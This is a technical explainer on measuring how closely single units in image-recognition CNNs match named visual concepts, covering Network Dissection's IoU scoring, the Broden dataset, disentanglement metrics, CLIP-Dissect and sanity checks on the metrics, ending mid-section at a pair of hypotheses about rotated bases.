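# Measuring how well single CNN units match single concepts, separately from accuracy

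## What unit-to-concept alignment measures and accuracy does not

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how closely single units in a convolutional neural network (CNN) used for image recognition match visual concepts that people can name, such as a dog, a wheel, a striped texture or the colour red. Its score is separate from classification accuracy, the usual measure, because two versions of a layer can support exactly the same predictions while the units of one match far more concepts than the units of the other.

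### Layers, units and representations

A CNN passes an image through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values it covers at each position. An activation function then transforms each sum. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Each filter produces one output channel, called a unit (many papers say "neuron"). For a given image, a unit has one activation value at each position, and the grid of these values is its activation map. High values show where the image contains whatever the unit responds to.

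Much of the early work used AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 with five convolutional layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) report in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that the first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and the fifth, conv5, has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Maps get coarser with depth, and each position covers more of the image. They estimate that a unit near the start of the network responds to a patch about 18 pixels across, and a unit at the end of the convolutional layers to a patch about 72 pixels across.

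At each position on the conv5 grid, the activations of the 256 units form a vector, with one coordinate per unit. The vectors at all positions together are the layer's representation of the image. Alignment with concepts depends on what each coordinate means individually, whereas a classifier can use the whole vector at once.

### How researchers measure discriminative power

Discriminative power is how accurately a classifier can tell classes apart using the representation. The simplest measure is the network's own accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images in 1,000 object categories and reached 57.4%. The other was trained on 2.4 million Places images in 205 scene categories, such as bedroom or art gallery, and reached 50.0%.

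That figure measures the whole network, including every layer after the one under study. To judge a single layer, researchers freeze the network and train a separate linear classifier on the layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call this classifier a probe and compare it to a thermometer because it takes a reading without altering the network. If h is the vector of activations, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which adds an offset to a weighted sum of the activations for each class and converts the results into probabilities. Only the weights W and the offsets b are learned. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio averaged or otherwise pooled each unit's map to one number and fitted probes at 16 depths. The probes' error fell from 94% at the first depth to 31% at the last.

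A linear classifier can also test a layer on a task the network was never trained for. When Zhou and colleagues put one on the ImageNet network's features, it classified scenes with 40.8% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the network trained on scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal paper on the method, also measures discriminative power with a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer.

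Probes do better with depth because the form of the information improves. The amount of information about the image cannot increase, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. A probe measures whether the information in a layer is in a form that suits a weighted sum.

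Probe accuracy therefore depends on whether a linear classifier can use the information in the units, not only on whether the information is present. But the classifier can combine all 256 units in a weighted sum, so its accuracy can be the same whether the class depends on one unit or two hundred.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe the two basic ways a network can encode things. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

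Suppose three units represent three concepts. In a local, or one-hot, code, exactly one unit is on at a time, so dog is 100, wheel is 010 and red is 001. An observer who sees the second unit switch on knows that the concept is wheel. Now suppose dog is 110, wheel is 011 and red is 101. The concepts are still perfectly distinguishable, but the second unit is on for both dog and wheel, so the observer has to look at another unit to tell which it is.

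One would expect networks to use distributed codes because they have advantages. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) shows that the number of inputs a one-hot code can distinguish grows in proportion to its size, while for a distributed code it can grow exponentially. With eight on/off units, a one-hot code can distinguish 8 inputs and a distributed code can distinguish 256. Hinton and colleagues add that distributed codes generalise without an extra mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same change in its connections also affects what it infers about gorillas, because the two animals are represented by similar patterns.

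A representation can be both "disentangled" and "distributed". Bengio and colleagues call a representation disentangled if it separates the factors that vary independently in the data, such as the light source, the shape of an object and its material. For example, a layer might have one unit for beds, one for lamps and one for windows, any combination of which can be active. These three units can describe eight kinds of room, so the layer is a distributed code for rooms, even though each unit has a single meaning. One-hot coding is the extreme case of this one-to-one match, in which only one unit can be on at a time.

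Real layers probably lie between the extremes, and theory alone cannot determine where. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still describes the correspondence between single neurons and single concepts as a fundamental question in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The paper also notes that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so some overlap (superposition) is unavoidable.

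### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

The training objective of an image classifier scores only the final output, so it doesn't require individual units in the inner layers to match meaningful concepts. The observation that some units match them anyway prompted Network Dissection.

Zhou and colleagues found object-detecting units in their Places network, which they had trained only on scene labels. They first checked whether objects mattered to the network's decisions. Starting from a correctly classified image, they repeatedly removed the segment whose loss hurt the classification least, until the network got the scene wrong. For bedrooms, the last correctly classified version still included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

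For each unit, they then collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut each down to the region responsible, and showed them to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, they included three images to which the unit responded poorly. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Units for colours and simple elements were more common in early layers, and units for objects and scenes were more common in later ones.

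In the last convolutional layer, after pooling, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. The lamp units differed, each responding to a particular type of lamp. The detected objects were mostly those that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene category, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was in the images. Of the 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that possible reasons are incomplete learning or a complementary code of textures and parts.

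This is good evidence that some units have a recognisable theme, but it covers only each unit's strongest responses. A unit whose 60 strongest responses are to lamps may also respond moderately to other things, in images the workers never saw. The procedure was also slow, and the journal version of Network Dissection gives this as a reason for an automatic measure, since human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as the later ResNets.

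### Interpretability as a match between single units and single concepts

Bau and colleagues start from the premise that whether a representation is "disentangled" depends on what people count as separate concepts. They therefore define interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts that people have named and marked in images. They score every unit against every concept by how much the unit's strongly active regions overlap the regions where the concept appears, measured as intersection over union (IoU). A layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units matches.

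They state directly that this measure "does not gauge the discriminative power of the representation". What it quantifies, in their phrase, is "disentangled interpretability".

Bau and colleagues matched concepts to single units because they wanted to know how disentangled a layer is, which a combination of units cannot show. They did this even though they expected inner layers to be partly distributed and cited earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units. If the method had accepted any weighted combination of the 256 units as a detector, finding the best combination for "lamp" would have amounted to training a linear probe for lamps, and the result would again have been a form of discriminative power. A layer with a dedicated lamp unit could then get the same score as a layer that spreads lamps over 40 units.

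A concept that a group of units represents jointly does not add to the score, which the journal version lists among the method's possible biases. A low score therefore shows that single units do not match the listed concepts, but the layer may still represent those concepts across several units.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection conflates alignment with concepts and interpretability to people, and that it is limited to single neurons and a fixed vocabulary. In their own experiments, people had to predict where a feature would respond in a new image or describe the feature in words. The objection seems right about the word "interpretability", and "disentangled interpretability" is the safer name for what the method measures. A unit could pass the threshold while matching a listed concept only loosely, and another could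 respond to something that people grasp at once but that no list contains.

Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a test for "any information about factor ____" in some part of the network, where the blank can be any label. High accuracy means that a later computation can extract the factor, whereas high alignment means that a person can read it off one unit. In the layer where lamps are spread over 40 units, a probe may detect lamps without error even though a person who inspects the units one by one finds none that matches lamps. Conversely, a layer with units that cleanly match sky, grass and wall would score on three concepts but might be useless for telling dog breeds apart.

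### Three separate scores for generative models

Researchers who study generative models, networks that learn to produce images from a short list of numbers, arrived at a similar separation. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, work with computer-rendered images, for which they know the factors that produced each picture. They train a regressor to predict every factor from the units of the representation (their term is "code variables") and record how much each unit contributes to each prediction. From this they derive three scores:

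- **Disentanglement** is the degree to which each unit captures at most one factor.
- **Completeness** is the degree to which a single unit captures each factor.
- **Informativeness** is how well the regressor predicts the factors from all the units together. Eastwood and Williams report it as a prediction error, so lower is better.

An invented example with four units and four concepts shows how the first two work. Each number is a unit's share in predicting a concept, so each concept's column adds up to 1.

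| | Dog | Wheel | Stripes | Red | Disentanglement of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness of the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |

Disentanglement is calculated for each row. It is 1 minus the entropy −Σ p log p, where the proportions p are the row's entries divided by their sum and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A unit that contributes to only one concept scores 1, and a unit that contributes equally to all concepts scores 0. Unit 4 is split evenly between two of the four concepts, so it scores 0.5. Completeness is the same calculation for each column, with the number of units as the base. Wheel scores 0.5 because two units share it. For the whole representation, disentanglement is an average weighted by each unit's total contribution,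 here 0.75, and completeness is a plain average, here 0.875.

Units 2 and 3 are perfectly disentangled, but the concept they represent is incomplete. The 15 building detectors in the Places network are another example, if "building" counts as one concept rather than several types of building.

The table does not show informativeness, because its entries are shares that add up to 1 whether the predictions are excellent or poor. Predictions from unit 4 may be poor, since a linear regressor cannot recover two independent concepts from a single number, but only the prediction error would confirm this.

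Eastwood and Williams used the scores to compare several models with ten units each on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. With random forests (ensembles of decision trees) as regressors, InfoGAN, a model whose training rewards recoverable codes, had the best disentanglement (0.91) and completeness (0.87). The variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard generative model, scored only 0.86 and 0.75, yet it predicted the angles and colours better, with an error of 0.09 against InfoGAN's 0.13. With a linear regressor, InfoGAN did better on all three measures. Evidently, much of the information in the VAE's units was in a form that a linear regressor could not use.

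The follow-up paper, *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), demonstrates this more clearly. It uses about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors, and builds two artificial representations directly from the true factor values. One gives every unit a nearly equal mix of all seven values, and the other gives each unit a single value with added noise. The scores below come from small neural networks used as regressors. Informativeness here is 1 minus the error, so higher is better.

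| Representation | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| True values, noisy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The mixed values allow perfect prediction but are almost impossible to interpret one unit at a time, while the noisy values show the opposite pattern, so neither kind of score can replace the other. The last row shows the first pattern in a real CNN, though ImageNet training would not lead a unit to detect factors such as camera height or the angle of a robot arm.

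Eastwood and colleagues also propose a score for ease of use, called explicitness, which is higher when a regressor needs less capacity to predict well. The mixed values scored a perfect 1.0 with neural networks, whose first step, a weighted sum, can undo the mixing. They scored 0.72 with random forests, because a decision tree splits on one unit at a time and needs many splits to undo a blend. A mixed layer is therefore equivalent to a clean one for linear classifiers and for networks that begin with a linear step, but not necessarily for every method.

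The disentanglement score also depends on the choice of regressor. Raw pixels from the robot-arm photographs scored 0.22 with neural networks and 0.84 with random forests. Network Dissection avoids this dependence by comparing each unit's map directly with the marked regions, without training a regressor. But it needs images with marked concepts. Unlike rendered images, ordinary photographs come with no record of the factors behind them, so Bau and colleagues had to assemble a collection in which people had already marked most of the concepts by hand.

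## Scoring one unit against one concept

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image datasets into Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) to get labelled concepts at every level, from colours to whole scenes.

### The images and labels in Broden

Two of the collections, ADE and Pascal-Context, contain photographs with outlined objects. Pascal-Part adds outlines of object parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures. The colour labels come from a program that assigns every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

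| Category | Where the labels come from | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour-naming program | 11 | 59,250 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Part | Pascal-Part and ADE | 234 | 854 |
| Object | Pascal-Context and ADE | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 in the journal version, probably because some words count in two categories. *Net2Vec* (2018), a later study that uses the same images, counts 682 concepts after leaving out scenes and textures, which equals 1,197 minus the 468 scenes and 47 textures. So the double counting seems to be among the other four categories, where a word like "door" could name an object in one collection and a part in another.

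The five collections use different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym so that each concept corresponded to one English word. They ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and they excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also removed concepts with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black".

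Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. In a photograph labelled "church", every pixel counts as church, including the sky. A unit that responds only to altars in church photographs can therefore score no higher against "church" than the fraction of pixels in those photographs that show altars. This affects texture scores less, since a texture usually fills its photograph.

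### From activation maps to a count of concepts

The procedure treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept, and then grades the outline. For a layer of a trained network, it runs as follows:

1. Pass every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of every unit k. The network needs no further training.
2. Pool unit k's activations at all positions in all images, and find the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of them. In symbols, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
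3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. Each grid value goes at the centre of the image patch that the unit responds to at that position.
4. Binarise the enlarged map. The mask M_k(x) contains the pixels where the value is at least T_k, and these are the pixels where the unit counts as active.
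5. For every concept c, compare the mask with the region L_c(x) that has the label c, using the intersection over union: IoU(k,c) = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|, where |·| is the number of pixels and both sums run over the images.
6. Label the unit with the concept for which its IoU is highest.
7. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector of the concept.
8. Count the different concepts that the layer's detectors have as labels. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

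Step 2 sets a separate threshold for each unit, so every unit is active at 0.5% of positions, whether its activations run into the hundreds or stay below 1. In conv5 of AlexNet, which has 13 by 13 positions per map, this averages a little less than one position per image. The active positions can cluster. For example, a lamp unit might have 20 in a photograph of a lamp shop and none in the next 22 photographs.

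The IoU in step 5 is a ratio of two totals over all images, not an average of per-image scores. If a lamp unit becomes active in a photograph without lamps, the active pixels enlarge the denominator and lower the score. Large lamps also count for more than small ones.

The sums include only images that have labels in the concept's category. For example, only OpenSurfaces supplies material labels, so a wooden table in an ADE photograph isn't labeled as wood. If the sums included that photograph, a unit for wood would score lower for responding to the table.

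Steps 6 and 8 discard some information. If a layer has five units, of which three detect lamps, one detects sky and one matches nothing, it has four detectors but only two unique detectors. A unit that qualifies as a detector for two concepts counts only for the one it matches better, so the other concept is left out of the unique detector count unless it is another unit's label. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

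The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This supports using the count to rank networks, but not to claim that, for example, "40% of this layer's units are interpretable", because the percentage depends on the cut-off.

### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose the scored images contain 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them (0.5%), a concept covers 20,000, and the two regions overlap on 1,500. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500/23,500 = 0.064.

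The unit passes, even though only 30% of its active area lies on the concept and that overlap covers only 7.5% of the concept's area. The match is still far better than chance. If the unit's active pixels fell at random, about 2% of them (100 pixels) would land on the concept, and the IoU would be 0.004.

Scores in this range are normal. On their project page, Bau and colleagues illustrate the method with 30 selected units from three networks. The units match houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293.

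One reason for the low numbers is the 0.5% threshold. Let p be the share of the scored pixels that the concept covers. The overlap between the unit's active area and the concept cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger. If p is above 0.005, the IoU is therefore at most 0.005/p, which a unit reaches when its whole active area lies inside the concept. This limit exceeds 0.04 only if p is below 0.125, so no unit can pass as a detector of a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. If p is below 0.005, the limit is p/0.005, which rules out concepts that cover less than 0.02%.

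Between these extremes, the cut-off is much stricter for large concepts than for small ones:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance | Share of the unit's active area that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
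| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% |

The chance column is the overlap, 0.005p, divided by the union, 0.005 + p − 0.005p. It never rises above 0.005, so a detector's score is always at least eight times what random placement would give on average. But the last column shows that the label "detector" can overstate the match. A detector of a concept that covers 1% of the pixels can have 88% of its active area elsewhere, whereas a unit with 80% of its active area on a concept that covers 10% just misses the cut-off.

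These figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels scored, which is only roughly true. Step 2 sets the threshold over all of Broden, but step 5 scores materials only on images with material labels and textures only on images with texture labels. A texture unit may be active mostly in the texture photographs. If it is active on 2% of their pixels, the upper limit for a texture rises from 12.5% to 50%. Interpolation also shifts the active share slightly, because T_k comes from the coarse grid and step 4 applies it to the enlarged map.

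For colours, the assumption is nearly exact because every image has colour labels. Eleven colour names divide all the pixels between them, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. To pass for a colour of that size, a unit needs about 74% of its active area to fall on it. No unit can pass for a colour that covers more than an eighth of Broden's pixels.

### Loosening the activation threshold

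Zhou and colleagues repeated the scoring of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, using activation thresholds from 0.25% to 4% of positions. Below 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. Above 0.5%, more and more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, the labels at 0.5% distinguished a unit that responds to paintings from one that responds to horses, but at looser thresholds both were labelled "brown" detectors.

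Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold shows what is specific about a unit. They say the two units really are somewhat sensitive to brown, and that the loose threshold mixes this broad preference with the narrow one.

The change also has an arithmetical cause, because a looser threshold favours large concepts whatever the unit does. When the threshold goes from 0.5% to 4%, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for an average colour but falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for an object that covers 1% of the pixels. Chance overlap also changes, and at 4% a unit unrelated to either concept would score about 0.029 against the colour, close to the cut-off, but only 0.008 against the object.

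The label "horse" describes a unit's strongest half-percent of responses, and "brown" may describe its moderate ones equally well. Comparing scores also requires knowing which threshold produced them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), an update of the method by Bau and several of the original researchers, uses the top 1% of activations and keeps the 4% cut-off for IoU, which doubles the size of the largest concept that can pass from 12.5% to 25% of the pixels. It also takes its labels from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, instead of from people.

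### Units that the procedure underrates

Zhou and colleagues list several biases, three of which concern the match between a single unit and a single concept.

Some concepts are not in Broden. One example is the corner of a room, which people recognise easily but have no common word for. A unit that responds to corners will get a low score or the label of something that tends to appear near corners.

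Other units respond to something finer than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. The nearest concept is "chair", and if such legs make up 3% of the chair area in the images, a unit that detects them perfectly would have an IoU of 0.03 with "chair" and would fail. Merging labels makes this more likely, because a unit that responds only to the left side of something has no matching concept.

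Maps can also be misplaced. Step 3 assumes that a unit responds to whatever is at the centre of its image patch, but some units respond to something off-centre, which shifts the enlarged map by a few pixels. The shift lowers IoU most for small objects. If a unit outlines a 20-by-20-pixel lamp perfectly except for a sideways shift of 4 pixels, the IoU drops from 1 to 0.67. For a 200-by-200-pixel square, the same shift lowers it only to 0.96.

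These biases mostly lower the scores, so a unit without a label may still have a clear meaning. The leniency towards small concepts raises scores instead. The two errors don't necessarily cancel, and their balance can differ between layers, for example if one layer has more units for fine details. The number of unique detectors is also biased towards layers with many units.

### Labels from an open vocabulary

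To add a concept to Broden, someone has to find images and outline the concept in each by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors, the other does the same for text, and the two vectors point in similar directions if the text fits the image. The candidate labels can then be any list of words, and the images need no labels. Oikarinen and Weng use the 20,000 most common English words.

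The method first computes how well each word fits each image, as the inner product of their CLIP vectors. It then averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image. Finally, it finds the word whose fit across the images most resembles the unit's activations.

The choice of similarity measure in the third step greatly affected how many labels were correct. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. On average across four image sets, 10% of the labels were correct with cosine similarity, which compares the two patterns over all images, and 77% were correct with the measure they adopted. With that measure, 95% were correct when the images came from ImageNet.

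That measure, called SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images with the highest mean activation for the unit. Let p(t|x) be the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image x. The word's score is Σ log(1 + w(p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t), where the weight w falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If w were 1, the sum would add up the log-probabilities, and one image that did not fit could rule out a word. Weights below 1 limit how much a single image can lower the score. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so subtracting its log lowers the score of a vague word that suits all of them.

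Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, using the 267 units whose class name is in Broden. CLIP-Dissect labeled 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. But a final-layer unit gives a single value for the whole image, so this test leaves out the location information that Network Dissection was designed to use. The result is better evidence about how well the methods name classes than about how well they label units in convolutional layers. Oikarinen and Weng also judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units directly and found a good match for 65.5% on average.

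The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that are absent from the images it uses. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection cannot do this, because the IoU with an absent concept is zero. The evidence for a CLIP-Dissect label can therefore be indirect, since the unit may not have been tested on any image of the concept.

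For measuring alignment, the main drawback is that taking the mean of the map discards where the unit was active. Oikarinen and Weng name this as their method's main limitation. A unit that responds to wheels and a unit that responds to the road beneath them can have similar means over a set of car photographs. The procedure also assigns every unit its best-matching word, however poor the match, so it needs a separate rule for deciding which units match a word well enough to count.

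More recent methods generate candidate labels and then test whether the unit responds as its label predicts, which ranking candidate words alone cannot establish. *LINE* (2026) has a large language model propose and refine labels over several rounds, and it labels a unit "hen" where CLIP-Dissect or an earlier method called INVERT gives "chicken". It also uses a generative model to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a barometer, for example, lowers the activation of the unit labelled "barometer". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) scores its proposed concepts by an activation rate, which measures how well a description agrees with the unit's behaviour and needs no correct answer to compare with. On ResNet-50, it did better by this measure than Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect.

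### Sanity checks for the measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing methods of grading the match between a unit and a concept into one framework. Each method needs only two lists of numbers, one for how active the unit is on each input and one for how strongly the concept is present in that input. An input can be an image, a pixel or a word. The methods differ in where the concept values come from and in the formula (metric) that compares the lists.

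Some metrics give a perfect score to concepts that are too broad or too narrow. Suppose six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on only the first three, so "pet" describes it perfectly. The share of active images that contain the concept is 1 for "pet", but also 1 for "animal". The share of the concept's images on which the unit is active is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 only for "pet", with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

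Oikarinen and colleagues call the first metric recall and the second precision. The names swap if the unit is treated as predicting the concept, as in the Mechanical Turk study of the Places network. Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept's positive labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until their number doubles, which imitates a description that is too general. If the original concept described the unit well, both changes should lower the score.

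Applied to the unit with 5,000 active pixels and the concept that covers 20,000, the two changes have these expected effects:

| Metric | Original labels | Half of the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.314 |
| Precision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| IoU | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.036 |

Only IoU falls both when the labels double and when half of them are removed. Recall rises slightly when the labels double, because a few of the new ones land on the unit's active area. Precision stays the same when half of the labels are removed. Accuracy, the share of pixels on which unit and concept agree, is nearly perfect throughout because most pixels have neither the concept nor unit activity, and it rises when labels are removed.

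Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests with 18 metrics on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if the score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. In the experiments with real units, IoU fell for 93.6% of them in the missing labels test and for 99.8% in the extra labels test. Recall fell for none in the extra labels test. This is a problem for any study that shows people only a unit's strongest images, because such a study measures recall. Precision fell for 46% in the missing labels test. Accuracy failed both tests. WPMI, from which CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI derives, passed with some settings and failed with others.

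Most failures occur because the concept is rare and the metric gives too much weight to inputs where nothing happens, which also explains the high accuracy in the table. Every metric except recall passed the extra labels test on units that are active for more than 10% of inputs.

The choice of IoU in 2017 therefore holds up well. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, however, the sanity checks are a minimum requirement. The checks also do not test Network Dissection's thresholds. A tight activation threshold brings IoU closer to precision, which fails the checks. When the concept is much larger than the unit's active area, the union is almost the same as the concept, so IoU is close to precision. For example, if a concept covers 10% of the pixels and contains 90% of a unit's active area, deleting half of the concept's labels lowers the IoU only from 0.045 to 0.043.

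IoU also did less well in a second comparison, which used units with known concepts, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. For each metric, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. (F1-score ties with IoU because it equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which ranks the pairs in the same order.) IoU probably did worse than correlation because it requires a yes-or-no value for each input, which discards how strongly the unit responds. No single threshold suits all units, which is consistent with the results for the painting and horse units.

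### How much a label depends on the images

A unit's label could also be an accident of which photographs are in the collection, because there are 1,197 concepts to choose from and some have only a few dozen images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat scoring as machine learning in reverse, since it finds a label that fits a given unit rather than a network that fits given labels. The statistical theory of how well a trained model generalises to new data therefore applies to labels too.

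With n examples in the union of the two regions and C candidate concepts, every concept's measured IoU is within a margin of √(ln(2C/δ)/(2n)) of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. If so, the true IoU of the concept with the highest measured IoU is at most twice this margin below the highest true IoU among the candidates.

In the example with a union of 23,500 pixels, the margin at 95% confidence would be 0.009 for one concept fixed in advance and 0.015 for the best of 1,197 concepts. With the wider margin, a measured IoU of 0.064 would still put the true value above 0.04, but a measured IoU of 0.05 would leave that in doubt. Both margins are optimistic because the formula assumes independent examples, and neighbouring pixels in the same photograph are far from independent. For a concept with 10 images, the real margin could be very wide.

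Simulations by Yan and colleagues confirmed that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For a concept present in one example out of a thousand, IoU was much more reliable than AUROC, another common metric, because the union always includes the examples on which the unit is active, however rare the concept is. Accuracy had the smallest error of all, but the sanity checks show that even a precise estimate of accuracy is weak evidence of how well the unit matches the concept.

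To test how stable the labels are, Yan and colleagues drew 100 image sets from Broden by sampling with replacement. They relabelled the units of three networks on each set, using Broden's concepts for both methods. The table gives the average share of the 100 runs in which a unit received its most frequent label.

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
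| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, rather than a CNN. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because the method uses the location of the activity. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer CNN, its labels are close to arbitrary. Accounting for 90% of the runs takes an average of about seven concepts per unit, compared with about two on ResNet-50. Some of this switching probably comes from units that match nothing well, for which several concepts have almost the same low score. A single run on ConvNeXt-Base would still give each unit one label, without showing that the labels vary between runs.

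Yan and colleagues therefore propose reporting a set of concepts for each unit instead of one. Their method adds the most frequent labels to the set until it accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs, and they prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and scores higher than all the others by a clear margin. For a unit that responds to the corners of rooms, the right concept is not among the candidates, and resampling from Broden would not reveal this.

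## Rotating a layer to lower its interpretability at the same accuracy

Network Dissection scores units, but the same procedure can score any weighted sum of the 256 activations in conv5, because such a sum also gives one value at each image position. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the 256-dimensional space of activation vectors. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A set of 256 directions at right angles to one another forms a basis, which is a set of axes for reading the layer. If most bases scored as well as the unit basis, a label such as "lamp detector" would not distinguish a unit from other directions in the layer.

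### Two explanations for units that match concepts

Some early evidence suggested that single units were no easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions. In a CNN trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the images for a random direction also looked as coherent as those for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. But they judged the images by eye, looked at only a few per direction, and did not count how many directions had a clear theme.

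Bau and colleagues turned the question into two hypotheses:

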